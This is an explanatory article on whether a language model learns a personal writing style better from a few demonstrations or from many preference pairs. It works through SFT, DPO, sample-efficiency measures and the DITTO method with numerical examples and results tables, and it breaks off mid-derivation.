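# Teaching a language model a behaviour with a few demonstrations or with many pairwise preferences

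## Demonstrations, preference pairs and what sample efficiency means

A person can teach a language model a way of writing by supplying finished examples, or by choosing the better output in each of many pairs the model generates. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a single author. Training a model on four short emails by the author worked at least as well as training it on 500 pairs the same author judged.

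A *demonstration* is a prompt together with a response that a person wrote or edited to show the desired behaviour. A *preference pair* is two responses to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better. Each counts as one *label*, or unit of human input.

Preference training usually combines comparisons from many people. Shaikh and colleagues say these methods need thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons to estimate well what people like, and they consider it infeasible to collect even thousands from one user. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which the median annotator, out of 3,603, made 67 comparisons. Other people's comparisons reflect their own tastes, so training can teach a model to write emails in one person's voice only if a small number of that person's labels is enough.

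### Policies and starting models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on the prompt and on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, $y_j$ is its $j$-th token and $y_{<j}$ are the tokens before that one. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms. A log-probability of −60, which is ordinary for a paragraph, corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{26}$.

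The letter $\pi$ stands for *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward has no obvious counterpart. In Go, winning provides one, but nothing comparable exists for an email that sounds like its sender, so the information has to come from people, through demonstrations or preferences.

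It also matters which model the training begins from. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over a vast body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, the example in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* by Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). A pretrained-only model has learned a great deal about language but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions, which happens in a later stage. The email experiment began after that stage, with Mistral Instruct 7B, which already did what users asked. The *starting model* is therefore an instruction-following model that has not yet been given anything from the person in question.

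Shaikh and colleagues gave authors' demonstrations to a version of Mistral that had only been pretrained, once as training data and once in the prompt. Its outputs won only about one in ten comparisons against DITTO, the researchers' own method, running on the instruction-following version. The researchers suspect that a handful of examples is too few to teach both instruction following and a personal style.

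This literature uses "base" for both kinds of model. Shaikh and colleagues call the instruction-following model the "base policy", while Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, call the pretrained-only model the "base model". A finding about how many labels a pretrained-only model needs may not carry over to an instruction-following one.

### Learning from a written response

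Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is the plainest use of a demonstration. It adjusts the model to make the demonstrated response more probable, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. If the model gives a demonstrated email a log-probability of −60, that email's loss is 60. Raise the log-probability to −56 and the loss drops to 56.

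Zeng and colleagues point out that, with the average taken over everything the demonstrator might write, minimising this loss amounts to minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrator's distribution of responses and the model's. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that $p$ produces. SFT is therefore imitation, and reinforcement learning researchers call it *behaviour cloning*, a technique that Sun and van der Schaar trace to a self-driving system from 1988. The loss has no term for responses the person would dislike, so their probability falls only because all probabilities must sum to one.

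### Learning from a choice

A preference pair has such a term. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. One answer drafts an apology with a new deadline, and the other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. The label records that the first answer was preferred, but not by how much, why, or what an even better answer would look like.

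To turn such verdicts into something a model can learn from, researchers usually assume that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that people choose the higher reward more often, though not always. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact. The probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

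The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The response with the higher reward is preferred 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2, while two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change these probabilities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this in two stages. The first fits a reward model, a network that outputs $r(x,y)$, so that the winners in the data score above the losers. The second looks for the policy that maximises

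$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies the prompts and the policy writes the responses. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as SFT left it, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for it: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

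They then showed how to skip the reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

That is, take the reference model and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it, because it runs over every possible response. But solving the equation for the reward gives

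$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the last term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It is easiest to read with a name for the shift in a response's log-probability, meaning how far training has moved it from where the reference model had it:

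$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)\}\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair, $y_l$ is the loser, and the average runs over all the preference pairs.

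### One pair worked through

In an invented example with one preference pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −50, so the loser is far more likely under that model. Training starts from a copy of the reference model and could have either of two outcomes.

| Model | Winner | Loser | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −60 | −50 | 0.69 |
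| Outcome A | −56 | −52 | 0.44 |
| Outcome B | −62 | −58 | 0.44 |

At the start, both shifts are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. In outcome A, the winner's shift is $+4$ and the loser's is $-2$. The difference is 6, which multiplied by $\beta$ gives 0.6, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.6) = 0.44$. In outcome B, both responses have become less probable, with shifts of $-2$ for the winner and $-8$ for the loser. The difference is again 6, so the loss is the same.

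DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between winner and loser relative to the reference model, whether or not the winner becomes likely. Even in outcome A, the model still assigns the loser about 55 times the probability of the winner. SFT on the winning response would distinguish the two outcomes, with a loss of 56 for A and 62 for B. In B, both responses lost probability to other text, which nobody has judged.

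The pair also has less effect on the update as training proceeds. Its weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the current margin, so it falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.35 once the margin reaches 0.6. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

A demonstration gives the model a response to imitate, while a preference pair shows which of two responses is better. In the standard recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses are sampled from the reference model, so how much a person can convey through preference pairs depends on what that model produces.

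### Two forms of sample efficiency

A method is more *sample-efficient* than another if it gets more out of each label. We can measure this by comparing performance at a fixed number of labels, or by comparing the number of labels needed to reach a fixed performance. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) separates the question of how much a given number of extra examples will improve performance from the question of how few examples will reach a given standard, for anyone buying data.

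Both forms appear in current work. *AERO* (2026), which studies how to use a limited number of preference labels well, compares methods by *win rate* (the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a method's output is chosen) when each has the same number of labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead measure how many labels a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Their algorithm, which picks informative pairs and updates the model as the verdicts arrive, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method trained on 200,000. They call this a gain of more than tenfold. A reward model supplied the verdicts in place of a human judge.

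The two measures can give wildly different ratios for the same pair of methods. Asghari and colleagues fit their win rates with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method. Suppose, with invented constants, that two methods share $a = 100$, that the steeper one has $b = 0.2$, and that the shallower one has $b = 0.1$.

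| Labels given to both | Steeper method's win rate | Shallower method's win rate | Labels the shallower method needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.5% | 60.3% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 80.1% | 68.5% | 1,000,000 |

At 10,000 labels the steeper method's win rate is only 1.17 times the other's, but the other method would need 100 times as many labels to match it. At 1,000 labels it would need 10 times as many. The ratio grows because the curves flatten at different rates, so catching up along the flatter one takes far more labels. Asghari and colleagues use this reasoning to go from a measured tenfold gain to a projected thousandfold gain at a million labels, which is an extrapolation well beyond their data.

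The same thing happens with measured curves. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) trained text classifiers with and without a written task description and averaged the horizontal distance between the two learning curves. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, the description was worth about 3,500 labelled examples. They note that on large datasets the benefit in examples persists while the benefit in performance shrinks, so the description can look as useful as ever or nearly pointless depending on which measure is reported.

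The email result is an example of the fixed-performance form. It compares 500 judged pairs with 4 demonstrations, or 125 pairs per demonstration. This ratio is a lower bound because the model trained on pairs had not overtaken the one trained on demonstrations after all 500 pairs. It holds for one author, one kind of task and one way of using the pairs, and a better way of using them would lower it.

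### Labels, hours and training pairs

The number of labels is a poor measure of effort. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 items in each of two datasets, taking 56 to 57 seconds per judgement on average, with idle pauses removed. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and both answers were long, a simple choice between two responses took 419 seconds. Making 500 judgements would take about eight hours at the first rate and 58 hours at the second.

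Writing a demonstration takes longer than choosing between two outputs, but how much longer depends on whether reading time is counted. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people spent about 2.5 minutes reading a passage, then about 4 minutes writing a summary or about 1.5 minutes making a comparison. A demonstration therefore took about 2.7 times as long as a comparison without the reading time, and about 1.6 times as long with it. The advantage of reinforcement learning from comparisons over copying demonstrations was also clearer when results were plotted against estimated human time than against the number of labels.

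The number of pairs that enter the loss is a third quantity, and it can be far larger than the number of labels. In the study of text spans, annotators chose between two responses and also marked the passages they disliked. A language model rewrote those passages, and each rewrite became the winner in a new pair. Marking passages as well as choosing took 455 seconds per item instead of 419, but produced 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one, which is more than nine times as fast per pair.

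The email comparison is similar. The 500 judgements produced 500 pairs, but the four emails produced many more than four, because DITTO pairs each email with outputs sampled from the model and assumes that the author's version is better. With ten samples per email, as in Shaikh and colleagues' main benchmarks, a single round of sampling gives 40 pairs without any further work from the author. The model trained on four emails therefore had little human input but many comparisons to learn from, and the quality of those comparisons depends on whether the author's version is in fact better.

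## How DITTO turns a few demonstrations into many comparisons

DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) works in rounds. Each round trains the model with DPO on pairs of demonstrations and model outputs. The updated model then answers the same prompts again, and its new answers serve as new rejected responses.

In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) call this general approach "trial-and-error fine-tuning" and cite earlier uses in machine translation and planning. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the name DITTO for an unrelated method, which uses written criticism from another model to train models to simulate people.

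### The algorithm step by step

The procedure starts with an instruction-following model and $N$ demonstrations. In each round, the model writes $M$ responses to each prompt, then trains for $K$ updates before the next round. In their main experiments, Shaikh and colleagues used 7 demonstrations, 10 responses per prompt and 10 updates per round, and stopped after 40 updates.

Training begins with a short run of SFT on the demonstrations, which stops once the loss on a batch falls to about 1.00. If that is the usual average per token, the model gives a typical token of the author's text a probability of about 37%, since $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. Shaikh and colleagues stop there to avoid overfitting the demonstrations before DPO begins. A model that had memorised the seven texts would reproduce them when sampled, and it would learn nothing from a pair whose winner and loser are the same text,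 because the two log-probabilities always move together. The model at the end of this stage is $\pi_0$.

Next, the current model $\pi_t$ writes $M$ responses to each of the $N$ prompts. These are *on-policy* samples, meaning that they come from the model as it stands at that point in training. DITTO then ranks everything written so far. With $H$ for the person's demonstrations and $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the samples from the first three rounds, the order after the third round is

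$$H \succ S_2 \succ S_1 \succ S_0$$

The demonstrations come first, then the newest samples, then the older ones in order of age. Two responses to the same prompt from different levels of the ranking make a preference pair. About 24 pairs go into each batch, in these proportions:

- 70% set a demonstration against a sample from the current round.
- 20% set a demonstration against a sample from an earlier round. Shaikh and colleagues call these "replay" comparisons.
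- 10% set a newer sample against an older one. These are the "intermodel" comparisons.

The pairs with current samples correct what the model does now, while replay helps prevent old mistakes from returning. For example, once the model stops opening emails with "I hope this finds you well", the phrase no longer appears in its current samples, so only the older samples can keep its probability down.

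Intermodel pairs rank the model's later responses above its earlier ones, which helps prevent memorisation. Without them, the preferred text in every pair is one of the seven demonstrations, and training on those pairs can lead the model to memorise them. A first-round sample can rank below the demonstration and samples from every later round, while a last-round sample can rank below only the demonstration, so training lowers the probability of the oldest samples most.

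Shaikh and colleagues chose the exact split by search rather than from theory. They compared three candidate mixes, using one author from each of their two collections of texts.

Each batch drives one DPO update, with $\beta = 0.05$. After $K$ updates the model writes a new set of responses, which enters the ranking just below the demonstrations, and the cycle repeats. The reference model in the DPO loss stays at $\pi_0$ throughout. (The pseudocode also uses the symbol $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before SFT, but the accompanying text places the fixed reference after it.)

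### Counting the pairs

Forty updates allow four rounds of sampling. The model writes 10 responses to each of the 7 prompts, for a total of 70 per round and 280 overall. DITTO can pair each response with the demonstration for its prompt and treat the demonstration as the better one, which gives 280 comparisons.

Samples from different rounds also pair with each other. For one prompt, two rounds of ten responses each make 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. There are six ways to choose two of the four rounds, and there are seven prompts, so the total is 7 × 6 × 100 = 4,200 pairs.

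| Updates | Samples so far | Possible pairs with a demonstration | Possible pairs between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 140 | 140 | 700 |
| 21–30 | 210 | 210 | 2,100 |
| 31–40 | 280 | 280 | 4,200 |

Training draws about 960 pairs from this stock, 24 at each of 40 updates, and most are repeats. No older samples exist during the first ten updates, so all 240 draws come from the 70 pairs then available, and each pair comes up three or four times. In the remaining 30 updates, a tenth of the 720 draws, or about 72, compare samples from different rounds. All the other draws in training come from 280 pairs, each matching one of the 7 demonstrations with a sample. The 960 draws therefore contain at most about 350 different pairs, which is still 50 for each demonstration.

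### When the ranking is wrong

No human judged any of these pairs. DITTO infers every winner from where the text came from, and the inference can fail.

Take a demonstration against a sample. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert policy as the one that earns the highest average reward by this person's standards, so no other policy can do better on average. But a model may occasionally write a better email than one the person dashed off, and DITTO will still record it as the loser. Shaikh and colleagues accept this and point to earlier work that trained on rankings of whole policies in the same way. They also give an inequality. Writing $y_w$ for a response from the better policy and $y_l$ for one from the worse,

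$$-\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_w)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y_l)]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the loss for the ranking of the two policies, which there is good reason to believe. The right side is the average loss over individual pairs, which training reduces. Suppose there are two pairs, and the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by 3 in one and falls short by 1 in the other. The average gap is 1, so the left side is 0.31, while the right side is the average of 0.05 and 1.31, or 0.68. The left side can never exceed the right, so reducing the right side lowers the upper limit on the left. This gives some reassurance about the overall direction of training, although it does not correct the mislabelled pair.

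The case for ranking newer samples above older ones is weaker. Shaikh and colleagues observed that the model tended to improve with each round, but they don't guarantee it. In their measurements, win rates fell by 3.4% at the second iteration before climbing again, so this ranking probably put some worse samples above better ones. The newer-over-older pairs make up only a tenth of a batch, which limits the damage.

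### Twenty authors

Shaikh and colleagues tested the method on two collections of texts that researchers use to work out who wrote a document. They used students' emails and blog posts on controversial topics from CMCC, and Reuters news articles from CCAT. They picked ten authors from each collection and trained a separate Mistral 7B model on seven texts by each author, keeping two or three more for validation and two or three for testing.

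The test prompts were new to the model, so it could not do well just by repeating what it had seen. In one case, a training prompt asked about Denver's decision to legalise small amounts of marijuana, and a test prompt asked whether the Catholic Church should adapt to the twenty-first century.

The six methods compared with DITTO included plain SFT, which trained on the same seven texts. Few-shot prompting put those texts in the prompt without any training, once with Mistral and once with the much stronger GPT-4. Both models were also tested with no examples.

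The last competitor was SPIN, the one most similar to DITTO. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human responses to those it wrote in the previous iteration. The judge was GPT-4, which is imperfect at judging style. It read a genuine text by the author and chose which of two outputs was closer to it.

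| Method | Model | CMCC win rate | CCAT win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| SFT | Mistral 7B | 56.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |
| Few-shot prompting | GPT-4 | 63.9% | 53.7% | 58.8% |
| SPIN | Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 62.1% | 56.8% |
| Few-shot prompting | Mistral 7B | 46.9% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| No examples | GPT-4 | 31.9% | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| No examples | Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 18.1% | 22.7% |

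Each win rate is measured against all the other methods combined. In each collection the seven scores average exactly 50%, as they must if every method is compared with every other equally often. DITTO's 77.1% includes many comparisons with models that had seen nothing by the author and were easy to beat, so it is not the rate at which DITTO beat SFT. The relevant comparison is between DITTO's score and SFT's, which differ by 11.7 points.

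SPIN scores 20.2 points lower than DITTO on these averages. Shaikh and colleagues give the correct figure in their introduction, but their discussion of the results gives the gap as 9.3 points, which doesn't match their scores.

Win rates also varied widely between authors, especially for the emails and blog posts, where SFT's ranged from 18% to 86% and DITTO's from 58% to 82%. SFT beat DITTO for one CMCC author and tied with it for another. About half of DITTO's lead in that collection comes from two authors for whom SFT scored only 18% and 28%. On the news articles, DITTO beat SFT for all ten authors, mostly by smaller margins. Part of DITTO's advantage seems to be that it fails less often.

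On CMCC, GPT-4 with examples in its prompt came closest to DITTO, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. DITTO's leads over every other method were significant in both collections. Shaikh and colleagues trained only Mistral 7B, so it is unclear how the gaps would change with a larger model.

### Emails for sixteen people

The people whose writing was used in the benchmarks never saw what the models wrote in their name. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each person chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an advisor for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. They could start from GPT-4 drafts, which they changed heavily. The average edit distance was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete rewrite.

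On the other two tasks, each participant chose between pairs of outputs from five methods without knowing which method had produced which output. Two of the methods, DITTO and SFT, used Mistral. The other three used GPT-4 with no examples, with the person's demonstrations in its prompt, and with a prompt the person had written and refined. Five methods make ten pairs, so the two tasks gave 20 choices per person and 320 in total. Each method appeared in 128 of them.

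| Method | Win rate | Wins out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% | 88 |
| SFT | 55.5% | 71 |
| GPT-4 with demonstrations | 51.6% | 66 |
| GPT-4 with the person's own prompt | 46.9% | 60 |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 27.3% | 35 |

The percentages come from the paper Shaikh and colleagues published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. An earlier version had 72.1% for DITTO and 60.1% for SFT, with the methods ranked in the same order.

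DITTO's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant, but the study was small. Each method contributed one output per task, so a person judged only two emails by DITTO, several times each, and only 32 of the 320 choices were between DITTO and SFT.

The study is still useful because the judges were the people the models were supposed to imitate. It also gives an idea of what they liked. Shaikh and colleagues compared word frequencies and found that GPT-4, even with demonstrations in its prompt, used "appreciate", "greatly" and "understanding" much more than DITTO did, often in stock phrases.

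One participant supplied an email about the film *Tenet*, full of slang and capitals, that ended with "watch it and tell me what you think mmmm-kay?" DITTO's email on a new task, sharing a recipe, had a similarly chatty tone, including an aside about what to call the dish, without copying all the slang. GPT-4 with demonstrations tended either to stay formal or to overdo the style. One of its recipe emails used the phrase "bomb-diggity recipe" in a subject line and opening made mostly of capitals and exclamation marks.

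Participants' own prompts did slightly worse than pasting in the demonstrations, although many of them had plenty of practice writing prompts. This is perhaps because people can recognise their own voice in an email without being able to describe it.

### Which parts do the work

DITTO begins with SFT on the same texts as the SFT baseline, so its lead must come from the comparisons and how it uses them. Imitation learning theory gives reasons to expect a gain. Shaikh and colleagues changed one part of the algorithm at a time and measured the result on the CMCC authors.

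| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No newer-over-older pairs | 68.1% |
| No replay pairs | 63.6% |
| All samples drawn at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated each round | 45.8% |

Drawing every sample at the start lowered the score by 12.8 points to 57.3%, close to the 56.8% that SFT scored on these authors in the main benchmark. The two figures come from separate sets of comparisons, so they may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that even many comparisons add little to SFT unless the samples are redrawn as the model trains.

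The DPO loss may explain this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has raised a demonstration's log-probability by 30 relative to $\pi_0$ and lowered a first-round sample's by 30. The margin between them is 0.05 × 60 = 3, and the pair's weight in the next update, $\sigma(-3)$, is below 0.05. The pair adds little to the update because the model has already learned to favour the demonstration over the sample.

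A fresh sample is text the model is likely to write now, so its log-probability has probably risen too, say by 10. The margin is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 and the weight is 0.27, more than five times as large, so fresh samples focus the training on mistakes the model still makes.

Updating the reference model did even more harm, lowering performance by 24.3 points. A new reference sets all the shifts back to zero. In the example, the pair with the fresh sample would return to a weight of 0.50, as if the model had made no progress on it. Training then keeps updating the model at full strength, and nothing holds it near its starting point. With only seven demonstrations, the model can easily keep widening the gap by memorising them. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting caused the drop.

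It may also be why SPIN did worse than plain SFT on this benchmark. SPIN's penalty ties each new model to the previous one instead of to a fixed starting point, and SPIN leaves out both replay and intermodel pairs. Letting the model move further from its starting point made sense for Chen and colleagues, who wanted responses that nobody could tell apart from human ones. They also had 50,000 demonstrations, which are much harder to memorise than seven. In that setting, SPIN raised a model's average score on a group of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16.

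The smaller differences in the table deserve less confidence. Removing the newer-over-older pairs reduced performance by only 2 points, and a cautious reader might leave these pairs out because they rest on the weaker assumption. Shaikh and colleagues also tuned their settings before making these changes and did not retune them afterward, so some of the altered versions might do better with different settings.

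The starting model probably matters as well. With few-shot prompting or SFT, the pretrained-only Mistral won only about one in ten comparisons against DITTO. Shaikh and colleagues didn't train that model with DITTO, so these results don't show how well DITTO would work on it.

### More rounds, more samples, more demonstrations

With more computing time, DITTO can get more out of the same demonstrations. For the CMCC authors, Shaikh and colleagues measured win rates that were 31.5% higher in relative terms after four iterations than after one, so a win rate of 50% would rise to about 66%. Beyond about six iterations, performance got worse, probably because of overfitting.

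Drawing ten samples per demonstration instead of two raised win rates by 21.1% and made the results more consistent across authors. Drawing more than ten brought no clear further benefit.

Compared with a single demonstration, two raised DITTO's win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and all seven by 15.4%. The last four demonstrations together added less than the third alone. On tasks like these, three or four examples provide most of DITTO's benefit, and writing a fifth may not be worth the effort.

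The choice of examples probably matters too. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate how consistent each author's demonstrations were, from 1 to 5, and found a correlation of 0.42 between the ratings and DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. With so few authors, this is only suggestive, but it makes sense that seven texts in one style are easier to learn from than seven in several. Someone who writes very differently to friends and to coworkers might do better with two separately trained models, and Shaikh and colleagues propose sorting a larger collection of texts by style for this purpose.

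All this sampling takes time. On a single data-centre GPU, training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes with DITTO and 2 minutes with SFT. Few-shot prompting needs no training. Fifteen minutes is a short wait for a model that writes one person's emails, but a company with a million users would have to pay for a million training runs and maintain a million sets of trained weights.

### What the model forgets

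A model that has learned to write like one person can lose other abilities. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that some of their trained models refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." They then took a model trained to write like one randomly chosen CMCC author and tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Training had reduced the share of problems it solved at the first attempt from 31% to 13%.

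The fixed reference model did not prevent this because DPO compares the trained model with it only on the responses in the training pairs, which here were all emails and blog posts. The loss does not measure changes in the model's answers to other kinds of prompt.

Shaikh and colleagues' remedy relies on having trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, the adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. For each new task, they showed the original model the task and the author's demonstrations, and asked it whether the task called for the specialised model or the general one. With this routing, the HumanEval score returned to 31%, the same as before training.

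That test covered one author, and programming problems are easy to tell apart from a student's emails. The router also has to choose one model or the other, so it preserves the old ability but can't combine it with the new style. For example, someone explaining a software bug to a colleague in their own voice needs the programming knowledge and the style in the same email.

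## Why training against the model's own samples can beat copying

DITTO and SFT learn from the same seven texts. DITTO's extra pairs contain nothing new about the author, but they include what the model would have written instead, which SFT never uses.

The first of two more general explanations for why copying falls short is that SFT trains the model to continue the author's text, but in use the model continues its own. An early mistake can lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Zeng and colleagues cite theory in which the resulting loss grows with the square of the text's length. They also cite newer work in which length does not have this effect, provided that training finds the exact minimum of the SFT loss, which is not possible for a language model. How much this explains is therefore unsettled.

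The second explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. SFT heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to anything the demonstrator writes. A model that cannot reproduce all of it spreads its probability widely, partly over text the demonstrator would never write. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence penalises the model for writing what the demonstrator would not, so it can settle on one kind of good response. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, found results that fit this explanation. SFT matched the demonstrator on harmless replies, where few kinds of answer are acceptable, but fell short on helpful ones, which vary more. The two tasks used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

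The reversed divergence is harder to minimise because it depends on how likely the person would be to write each of the model's samples, which nobody knows. One solution is to train a classifier to tell demonstrations from samples. If the classifier is as accurate as possible, we can calculate from its output how many times more likely the person is than the model to write a given text. The logarithm of that ratio can serve as a reward.

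### From two learners to one loss

Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO from online imitation learning, in which two learners train together. One learns a reward that ranks the person's texts above the model's:

$$\min_r \; -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The other adjusts the policy to maximise the RLHF objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, written $\mathcal{J}(\pi)$ below.

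The superscript in $\mathcal{D}^{\pi}$ matters. The losing responses come from the policy, so the comparisons change whenever the policy does.

Taken literally, this would require a full run of reinforcement learning after every adjustment to the reward. The closed form behind DPO removes that inner problem. Every reward has a best policy and every policy is the best one for some reward, so choosing a reward and choosing a policy are the same choice. Substituting for $r$ leaves a single problem, written with the shifts $\Delta$ in log-probability used earlier:

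$$\min_{\pi} \; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\{\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\}\big)\big]$$

This is the DPO loss on data that is continually resampled from the policy. DITTO approximates it by keeping each set of samples fixed for ten updates and then drawing more.

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows why it matters to keep drawing new samples from the model. Suppose a reference model gives two responses half the probability each and never produces a third, and the only label ranks the first above the second. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty puts all the probability on the first response. The DPO loss is just as low if some of the probability goes to the third, which nobody has judged and which may be nonsense. Training on fixed data doesn't correct this, but if the policy keeps supplying new samples, the third response will appear among them and be ranked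 below a demonstration.

### How often the labels are wrong

The derivation assumes that the person's responses earn more reward *on average* than the model's, but the loss treats the person's response as the winner in every pair. That label is wrong more often as the model improves.

In an invented example, a prompt has two possible replies, a good one with a reward of 1 and a dull one with a reward of 0. The person writes the good reply 80% of the time. DITTO pairs the person's reply with one sampled from the model and always labels the person's reply the winner. Only pairs with two different replies affect training.

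| How often the model writes the good reply | Pairs where the good reply wins | Pairs where the dull reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 8% | 18% |

At first, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by four to one. Once the model is as good as the person, half of the useful labels are wrong, so the effects of the correct and wrong labels roughly cancel. If the model improves further, wrong labels outnumber correct ones, and training pushes it back toward the dull reply.

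Comparisons with current samples therefore bring the model up to about the person's level and keep it there. Similarly, Chen and colleagues proved that SPIN's training settles only when the model's distribution of responses matches that of the demonstrations. They acknowledge that this limits performance. With only seven demonstrations, a perfect match would also be undesirable, because it would mean memorising them. DITTO's fixed reference model holds the policy back slightly more. If the reference writes the good reply half the time and $\beta$ is 0.05, the model in the example settles at about 79%.

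### Doing better than the demonstrator

Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless argue that DITTO can surpass the person it learns from. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximises $\mathcal{J}$ for the person's true reward, $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that DITTO finds, and $\mathcal{D}_E$ the demonstrations. Their Lemma 3.1 guarantees that $\hat{\pi}$ earns more reward on average than the demonstrations if

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r] \;>\; \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{\pi}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

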